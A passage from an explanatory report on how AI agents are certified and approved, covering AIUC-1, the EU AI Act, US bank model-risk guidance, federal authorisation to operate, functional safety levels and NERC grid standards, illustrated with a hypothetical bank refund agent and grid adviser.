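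AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would bear losses from certified agents. This argument is somewhat convincing for losses that the policies cover, but weaker for harm that falls below a deductible, exceeds a policy limit or never leads to a claim, such as a customer's wrongly refused refund. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence".

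ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. AIUC may well be independent, but impartiality is harder to establish when the same company helps an applicant pass and then sells that applicant insurance.

### Which systems the EU classes as high-risk

The EU AI Act makes conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including these three:

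- Credit: systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud.
- Public benefits: systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
- Infrastructure: safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

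A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts benefit applications by type might qualify. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals, and a provider that relies on it must document its reasoning.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because it settles disputes about past card charges and doesn't assess anyone's credit. If the bank extended it to decide requests for mortgage holidays, it might start judging customers' ability to repay and could then be high-risk. The grid adviser is harder to classify. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Software that warns of dangerous overloads fits that description better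 than software that finds the cheapest route for electricity.

The Act's second group of high-risk systems consists of AI in products, such as some medical devices, that already need outside assessment under certain EU product-safety laws.

The other high-risk duties, like the logging duties, start in December 2027 for Annex III uses and in August 2028 for regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendments, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months. It warns against saying "the AI Act was delayed", because the amendments left existing duties in force and added two prohibited practices.

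### Article 15 and the CE mark

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including faults in their surroundings. The article allows robustness to come from technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

This is weaker than a duty to fail secure. The article mentions the fail-safe plan only as one possible method and does not specify what a system should do when a control is unavailable. The separate cybersecurity duty covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. A provider could reasonably argue that the two duties together require a payment or credit system to fail closed, but this requirement is not explicit in the text.

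For the credit, benefits and infrastructure uses on the list, the provider assesses its own system. Under this procedure, which the Act calls internal control, the provider does three things:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system does too.
3. It checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system in use match the documentation.

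An outside assessor, known as a notified body, must check some biometric systems, mainly where the provider has not fully applied the relevant official standards. For AI in regulated products, the law covering the product determines the procedure.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that the system meets the Act's requirements and any other EU law that calls for the mark. The provider takes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration. In ISO/IEC terms, the CE mark on a self-assessed credit model is a declaration, not a certificate. Readers can tell the difference because, if a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

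The mark also covers the system as its provider supplies it. A bank that buys a credit model with a CE mark still has to show that its own credentials, data feeds and approval steps work. If the bank substantially modifies the model, it may take on the provider's duties. If the refund agent is not high-risk, it can't carry the mark under the AI Act.

### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn general duties, such as those in Article 15, into detailed requirements. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities start by assuming that its system meets the parts of the Act the standard covers. A provider can use another method but must then justify it without this presumption.

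In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to make the overdue standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. At a committee meeting the following month, the European Commission stressed that the standards were urgent. Some drafts were further along than others at that point (CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*).

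The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after a standard is published, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act. The presumption applies only once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, so a bank preparing for December 2027 should check the Journal before relying on any standard. Until that reference appears, a provider of a credit system can still assess itself, but it has to decide largely alone what "as resilient as possible" means.

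### Certifying a system that keeps changing

The main argument for certification is that the assessor is independent. The bank's staff designed the refund agent's tests and want it to go live, so an outsider may notice problems they have a motive to overlook. Certification also lets a customer compare suppliers without reading a separate package from each, and gives a small bank access to specialist testers it couldn't employ.

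However, comparability depends on each certificate's scope. If one AIUC-1 applicant includes its payment tool in the audit and another leaves it out, both hold the same certificate but have shown quite different things. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the safety and societal requirements, which rewards applicants for good paperwork.

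The other objection is that certificates suit stable products, whereas agents change often. Suppose the refund agent undergoes a material change every six weeks on average, at random times. Each assessment covers the version in use that day, and nobody reassesses it until the next scheduled date. If T is the number of weeks between assessments and m the average number of weeks between changes, the latest assessment matches the live agent for this share of the time:

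(m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

| Time between assessments | Share of time that the assessment matches the live agent |
|---|---|
| One year | 12% |
| Three months | 41% |
| One month | 71% |
| One week | 92% |

The bank could freeze the agent between assessments, but it might then postpone security fixes to protect its certificate. Automatic expiry is a better remedy, but the table shows that even monthly expiry would leave the bank relying on an outdated assessment more than a quarter of the time, and would require twelve assessments a year.

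Suspending the certificate as soon as something changes avoids most of this gap. AIUC gives the FSB a long list of changes that should trigger reassessment, including new models, prompts, tools, permissions and approval thresholds. It generally prefers to repeat only the affected tests, provided the institution can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. Software can detect many of these changes by comparing fingerprints, but it can't detect when a supplier alters a hosted model without notice. Some triggers, such as a new method of attack, arise outside the system.

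Continuous monitoring can catch some of what fingerprints miss because it tracks the agent's behaviour, but it mostly reveals failures that have already started. If somebody removes the daily cap, the payment figures will look normal until the first day that refunds exceed 20,000 dollars. The monitor should therefore also read the live settings and attempt harmless test payments that the software ought to refuse. The results should go directly to the certifier, since a summary from the bank would again be first-party evidence.

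EU law deals with change less strictly. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but if a system continues to learn in use, the provider can describe some future changes in advance so that they do not require one. A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system can last up to four years. That may suit a face-recognition system with a fixed purpose, but a bank using an agent whose tools change every few weeks would still need its own monthly evidence.

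### What the refund agent would still need

With its package complete, the bank could apply for an AIUC-1 certificate. It already has the restricted tools, the payment caps and the logs, but it would still lack several things:

- An audit by an accredited firm, and AIUC's own technical evaluation. The bank's 1,000 test complaints would be useful background but can't replace them.
- Quarterly outside tests for hostile inputs, harmful or out-of-scope outputs, invented facts and misuse of tools, as far as these apply to the agent.
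- Policies that the package does not cover, such as how the bank uses and deletes customers' data, how it vets the model's supplier, and how it tells customers that they are dealing with AI.
- The model developer's test results on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The bank's two open findings might not prevent certification. Human approval is optional under AIUC-1, so the audit might not cover the poor catch rate of 40 in 50. The standard also sets no time limit for revoking an agent's authority. The risk committee should insist on fixing both, whatever the auditor decides.

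An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would treat the package as one example of how the bank manages AI, and would also want to see bank-wide policies, responsibilities and internal audits. Common Criteria certification would require a security target and an evaluation by a licensed laboratory. The payment function would be a better candidate for this than the whole agent, because it is ordinary code that rarely changes. The bank could have an outside evaluator test the payment limits thoroughly once, and use its monthly package to cover the model, prompts and staff.

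Even with all of these certificates, the institution would still have to decide whether the agent should go live. In AIUC's refund example, the institution decides whether the deployment falls within its risk appetite, and neither the assessor nor the tool's supplier can make that decision for it.

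## Obtaining approval in finance, government and critical infrastructure

A US bank's own risk committee decides whether an AI agent that issues refunds goes live. No regulator licenses the agent, but examiners may object afterwards. In a US government agency, a named official has to sign off on a system before it may run. In critical infrastructure, the approval required depends largely on what the AI is connected to. A system that only displays advice on a screen may need no outside approval, while a function that protects people from an explosion normally needs an independent assessment.

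### SR 26-2 and the agents it leaves out

The main US guide to managing models in banks was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter of April 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also supersedes a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew a handbook booklet for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

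SR 26-2 describes good practice for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and for smaller banks with unusual exposure to models. A bank states what each model is for, tests it, keeps an inventory and monitors results. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need prevents that, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made.

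A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also leaves out rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In the refund system, the language model that requests payments is therefore out of scope because it is generative, and the policy check and payment function are out of scope because they are ordinary rules. If the bank uses a conventional statistical model to spot signs of fraud, that model is in scope, even though it can only send a case to a person.

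The bank must still manage the agent despite the exclusion. Under the same footnote, the bank's own risk management and governance practices determine suitable controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The guidance would not be binding even if it covered the agent, since the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

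### The law that applies anyway

Consumer law binds the bank whether a clerk or an AI agent handles the complaint. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards, a US bank generally has ten business days to investigate a reported error. If it provisionally credits the customer within those ten days, it can usually take up to 45 days, or 90 for purchases in shops. For credit cards, Regulation Z allows two billing cycles, but no more than 90 days.

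These deadlines continue to run while the agent is in its safe state. With staff handling only 300 cases a day, the queue grows by 1,700 a day, so 3,400 people are waiting after two days. If the agent stays down, a customer who joins the queue then will wait

3,400 / 300 ≈ 11.3 working days

If these are debit-card complaints, the bank will miss the ten-day limit even though its payment function failed closed as designed. The safe state therefore needs to let staff issue provisional credits in bulk, under their own authority. The refund agent's evidence package doesn't cover this, because its fault tests end when each complaint reaches the staff queue.

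### The missing request and the framework for examiners

When the regulators issued SR 26-2, they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request imposes no rules, but agencies use the replies to decide whether to write some. In mid-June the regulators were still planning the request, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report, and there is no sign that they have issued it since.

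According to Reuters' sources, examiners have asked banks about AI in relation to lending, identity checks, sanctions screening, suppliers and their subcontractors, "kill switches" and contingency plans. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October the questions had moved on to whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems and whether they use Chinese-developed technology. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, so they indicate what examiners care about but not how often a weak answer has consequences.

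The OCC has since filled part of the gap for the banks it supervises. On 4 November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners assess banks' use of AI. The framework, OCC (2026), has sixteen components under six headings and mainly covers generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow, however simple the technology. In the OCC's example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

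The framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless reads it as a guide to what examiners may consider. A sensible bank will prepare for those questions. Set against the six headings, the refund agent's package has some gaps:

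| Heading | What the package already holds | What an examiner could still ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The written claim, with permitted and prohibited actions | Who may call on the agent, and when the bank would suspend it |
| Risk | The payment caps and the floors | Why losing up to 20,000 dollars a day is tolerable |
| Control | The rulebook, the credential tests and the planted errors | Privacy, and compliance with the dispute deadlines |
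| Oversight | A named owner and the open findings | What senior managers learn about all the bank's agents together |
| Resilience | Fault tests and stop drills | How the disputes service would run if the model's supplier closed |
| Assurance | Test results and records | Internal audit's opinion, and a review of the supplier |

The biggest gap in an evidence package is the reasoning about risk. The package can prove that the daily cap works, but someone at the bank has to explain why the cap is $20,000 and not $2,000.

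In September the same three regulators and the National Credit Union Administration also proposed new guidance on supplier risk (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In November they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). A bank whose agent runs on another company's model should expect the guidance to change.

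State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, often alongside a federal regulator. In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting banks' AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Examiners may therefore ask a small state bank detailed questions about its agent, even though SR 26-2 is mostly not meant for such banks.

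### Singapore, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Unlike the US regulators, Singapore's MAS made no exception for agents. Its AI risk guidelines, finalised on 7 October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions must make clear who is accountable, manage risks from development to retirement, and apply the guidelines in proportion to their risks. They also remain accountable for AI that outside companies develop or run for them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.

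The MAS guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, and institutions can phase them in. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives that date for oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for controls over the AI life cycle. The guidelines are not law, but MAS considers an institution's compliance when it assesses the institution's risk. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful. MAS's runtime framework, SAFR, remains voluntary.

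The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding law and has applied since 17 January 2025. It regulates information technology in finance generally, so it covers an agent as part of the bank's systems without needing a definition of AI. Several of its duties bear directly on failure:

- The bank's management body carries the final responsibility for technology risk.
- The bank must test its continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions.
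- It must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.
- It must keep a register of its technology suppliers and have an exit plan for those behind critical or important functions.

If refunds count as such a function, replacing the agent's model could well be a substantive change that would require the bank to repeat its recovery tests. The package already requires some retesting after a model change, but it has no exit plan. The old web form that takes over when the model's host is down may not be adequate for the months it takes to find a new supplier.

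DORA does not require a system to fail closed. A bank could restore its refund service within minutes by skipping the limit check, which would meet a recovery target but break the bank's own policy. The evidence for DORA should therefore cover both how long the recovery took and what the controls did during it.

UK supervisors mostly apply general rules too. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, which cover AI models, have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Other rules require banks to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the longest disruption that customers or markets could bear. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these tolerances. Senior managers can be held personally responsible for failures in their area. For the refund agent, an impact tolerance usefully complements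 the fault tests because it adds a time limit to the commitment that complaints go to staff.

According to Anand and colleagues, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank fear that AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had expected, so they are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

### Authorisation to operate in the US government

Federal information security law and the White House budget office's Circular A-130 require an agency to authorise its information systems before they run. The usual procedure comes from NIST's Risk Management Framework (SP 800-37, revision 2), which has seven steps. A federal benefits office would usually follow it for an agent that reads applications, checks them against other records and proposes a decision to an official.

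1. **Prepare.** The agency names the system's owner and the authorising official. It also draws the authorisation boundary, which lists everything the decision will cover. If the boundary leaves out the agent's connection to the tax records, nobody will have accepted the risk of that connection.
2. **Categorise.** The agency rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. The system takes the highest of the three ratings. If a leak would do moderate harm, altered decisions high harm and a day's outage low harm, the whole system is rated high.
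3. **Select.** The rating determines a starting set of controls from SP 800-53, about 290 for a moderate system and 370 for a high one. The agency then adds or removes controls to suit the system.
4. **Implement.** The owner puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan.
5. **Assess.** An assessor examines and tests the controls and reports which ones work. Each weakness goes into a plan of action with a deadline.
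6. **Authorise.** The official reads the plan, the assessment and the list of weaknesses, then accepts the remaining risk or refuses. An approval can carry conditions and an end date.
7. **Monitor.** The owner reports changes and new weaknesses. A significant change can lead to a new decision.

The rating in the second step affects which fail-secure controls apply. NIST's baselines include SC-24, on failing in a known state, and SC-7(18), on boundary devices that fail secure, only for high-impact systems. If the benefits office rated the harm from altered decisions as moderate, neither control would apply unless somebody added it.

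An evidence package like the bank's would help with the fifth and sixth steps. Its fault tests are better evidence about SC-24 than a paragraph in a security plan. But it doesn't cover staff vetting, server room locks, backups or most of the other controls in the baseline. The official also accepts a risk on behalf of the agency and the public, so the file has to describe what could go wrong for applicants in terms a person without technical training can weigh.

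### FedRAMP and NIST's overlays

If the agent's model runs in a commercial cloud, the agency would normally look for a service that has been assessed under FedRAMP. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022 so that many agencies can reuse one assessment. The law requires agencies to presume that the assessment is adequate, although an agency can ask for more if it shows a need.

A FedRAMP assessment does not replace the agency's own authorisation. It covers the cloud service as the provider runs it, but not the credentials, prompts and tools the agency adds. An agency could, for example, give a thoroughly assessed model write access to the country's benefit records, and only the agency's authorising official could refuse this.

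SP 800-53 predates agents that choose their own actions, and NIST is adapting it through overlays. An overlay specifies changes to the controls for one type of system, so that each agency does not have to work them out alone. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using and adjusting predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. An overlay binds an agency only if the agency or a higher authority adopts it. An authorising official can use even a draft as a list of questions for the system's owner.

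### High-impact AI and the people it affects

An authorisation to operate mainly settles whether a system is secure enough, not whether the government should use it to decide who gets a disability benefit. The US Office of Management and Budget addressed that second question for civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, which replaced a 2024 memorandum from the previous administration. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

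For such uses, the memorandum sets minimum practices, which agencies had until April 2026 to put in place:

- testing before deployment, under conditions close to real use;
- a written impact assessment, including the purpose, the expected benefit and the quality of the data;
- continued monitoring for poor performance and harm;
- training for the people who operate the system;
- human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm;
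- a way for people to have a decision reviewed and to appeal it;
- feedback from users and the public.

An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Memorandum M-25-21 predates Executive Order 14434, published on 2 October 2026, so an agency should confirm with the budget office which text is current before it bases its file on the memorandum.

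The benefits agent would probably count as high-impact even though an official signs each decision, because its proposal could still be the principal basis for that decision. A package like the bank's would cover the testing and some of the monitoring, but not the appeal route, the public feedback or any comparison with how well the office decided cases before. The appeal route is also a safeguard, because if the agent wrongly proposes a refusal and the official approves it without checking, the applicant may be the only person left to notice the mistake.

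Canada combines these matters in one scheme, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result. The score puts the system at one of four levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards and a more senior approver. The head of the department must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. At both of these levels, a human must also make the final decision, and the department must have plans for continuing the service if the system is unavailable.

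In the US scheme, a security official could approve the benefits agent before anyone has examined its effect on applicants. In the Canadian scheme, the department assesses that effect at the start by filling in a questionnaire, but it may have reasons to prefer a lower score, much as banks have reasons to give their agents a favourable autonomy tier.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers use functional safety standards in plants and networks where a failure can injure people. The parent standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It gives each safety function, such as "stop the pump when the pressure reaches 10 bar", a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much the function has to reduce a particular risk.

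Take a water plant with invented figures. Without protection, the pressure would become dangerous once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator will tolerate a burst pipe once in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 times a year. The protective function may therefore fail on at most

0.0005 / 0.1 = 0.005

of the occasions when the plant needs it, or one in 200. That is SIL 2.

The standard treats functions that act rarely differently from those in frequent or continuous use. For the first kind, it limits the probability of failure each time the function has to act. For the second, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. By the 3/n rule, with 95% confidence, testing alone would need this much failure-free operation to reach each limit:

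| Level | Failures per demand, below | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 |

For hardware, engineers avoid the long test times by combining the known failure rates of parts. Software does not wear out, so it has no such rates. It fails because somebody made a mistake, and it will fail every time the same conditions return. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes how to develop software at each safety integrity level: precise requirements, restricted programming methods, reviews, and tests that trace back to each requirement.

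### Why a learned component does not fit

In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that meets it, such as the line that stops a pump at 10 bar, but cannot trace it to a particular weight in a neural network. Running every line of a program is a normal measure of how thorough its tests are, but it shows almost nothing about a network because nearly every input runs the same lines.

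The remaining evidence is statistical, and it holds only for inputs like those in the tests. A network that recognised 3,000 simulated pressure faults might meet the numerical target for SIL 3 and still miss a pressure fault that follows a flood. Installing a second copy of the network does not help much, because both copies are likely to make the same mistake. Retraining creates a new component, and the old evidence may not apply to it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only briefly and advises against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

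The usual solution is to keep the learned component out of the safety function. A network may set the most efficient pump speed, while a simple pressure switch stops the pump at 10 bar whatever the network does. The SIL then applies to the switch. The bank's 500-dollar cap in the payment function works the same way.

Suppose the network's bad choices push the pressure towards the danger point once a year instead of once in ten years. The switch must then fail on no more than 0.0005 / 1 = 0.0005 of those occasions, or one in 2,000, which is SIL 3. A switch that was reliable enough before the operator added AI may therefore be inadequate afterwards, even if the safety system is unchanged. The plant's evidence should include how often the AI's choices make the switch act.

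### The ISO/IEC work

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, gives two criteria for assessing a component: how well existing safety methods suit the technology, and how close the component is to the safety function.

The technology is classified by how well engineers can show that it is safe. Class I covers AI that they can develop and check using existing standards. Class II covers AI that does not fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and other ways to show that it has them. Class III covers AI for which no such methods are known. A separate scale for use runs from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, through AI that helps engineers develop one, to AI separate enough to have no effect on it. The network that sets the pump speed falls between these extremes because it can indirectly create danger. A general-purpose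 language model fits Class III best, and few engineers would defend putting one inside a safety function.

TR 5469 is a technical report and therefore only informative, so nobody can claim conformity with it. The committees have been preparing a more demanding successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, but it was still in draft in 2025. Until assessors have requirements to apply, an operator who wants a SIL for a learned component has to persuade an assessor with an argument specific to that case.

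### The North American electric grid

The grid adviser, which recommends how to reroute power after a line fault, would come under the mandatory standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves these standards, and penalties can exceed a million dollars a day for each violation. As of 2025, the standards did not mention AI. Nobody approves an adviser in advance, so the operator decides whether to use one and must then prove compliance to auditors.

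The cybersecurity standards apply to computer equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An adviser that engineers rely on just after a fault could easily meet that test. The operator cannot argue its way out by pointing to redundant equipment, because the definition tells it to disregard redundancy. If the adviser is covered, these duties matter most:

- **Network access (CIP-005).** The operator must give a reason for each permitted connection and deny all others by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. A model hosted on the internet is hard to reconcile with this.
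- **Changes (CIP-010).** The operator records the software and settings of each system. At the most important control centres, it tests changes before they go live and looks for unauthorised ones at least every 35 days. A supplier that updates a hosted model without notice would defeat both.
- **Logs (CIP-007).** The operator keeps security logs for at least 90 days and raises an alert when logging fails. These logs cover events such as logins and malicious code, and would not explain a recommendation.
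- **People (CIP-004).** Anyone with electronic access to important systems needs training and a background check going back seven years. An agent cannot have a criminal record, so the operator has to find some other ground for trusting it with access.

NERC's operating standards cover failure in more detail than its cybersecurity standards do. Transmission operators must staff their control rooms with NERC-certified personnel, and NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from such personnel. The AI adviser can therefore recommend a switching operation but cannot order one. The operator must also assess its network at least every 30 minutes, whether or not the adviser is working (TOP-001). If a whole control centre is lost, a backup must take over within two hours (EOP-008).

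Another standard, TOP-010, requires an alarm for the failure of the alarm system itself. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working, and nobody in the control room noticed for more than an hour. The operators took the silence to mean that all was well while their lines were failing, and about 50 million people lost power. Similarly, if a grid adviser freezes and shows no recommendations, an engineer may conclude that none are needed. Its screen should show the age of the last assessment and raise an alarm when that age passes a limit.

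An evidence package like the bank's would record a grid operator's tests, versions and fault results, but it would lack the proof that NERC's auditors ask for on each requirement. The auditors may also look back about three years, while the refund agent's package expires after a month, so the operator would have to keep every expired package.

### The three settings side by side

| | Finance (US) | Government (US) | Infrastructure (US grid) |
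|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The bank, with examiners reviewing afterwards | A named authorising official | The operator, with auditors reviewing afterwards |
| What do they ask to see? | Purpose, risk, oversight, suppliers, stop controls and contingency plans | Security plan, assessment and list of weaknesses; an impact assessment for high-impact AI | Proof of compliance with each requirement |
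| What is binding? | Consumer law, and the ban on unsafe or unsound practices | Information security law and budget office policy | NERC's standards |
| What is only advice? | SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework | NIST's overlays, unless an agency adopts them | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
| What does the baseline package lack? | Reasons for the limits, dispute deadlines, supplier exit | Most security controls, appeals, public feedback | Three years of compliance records, staff certificates |

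Banks and grid operators seldom publish their decisions on particular AI systems, so public examples are rare. One clear refusal came on 4 February 2025, when the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed Australian government bodies to remove all products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from their systems and devices and to prevent their use. The direction cited an unacceptable security risk, based on the amount of data the products collect and a foreign government's power to demand it. It allowed exceptions, with safeguards, for purposes such as national security and regulation.

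DeepSeek could not have reversed this decision with better test scores or fault tests, because the objection was to who could obtain the data. An agency, bank or utility that plans to build on a supplier's model should therefore find out whether its government would accept the supplier before spending months testing the agent.
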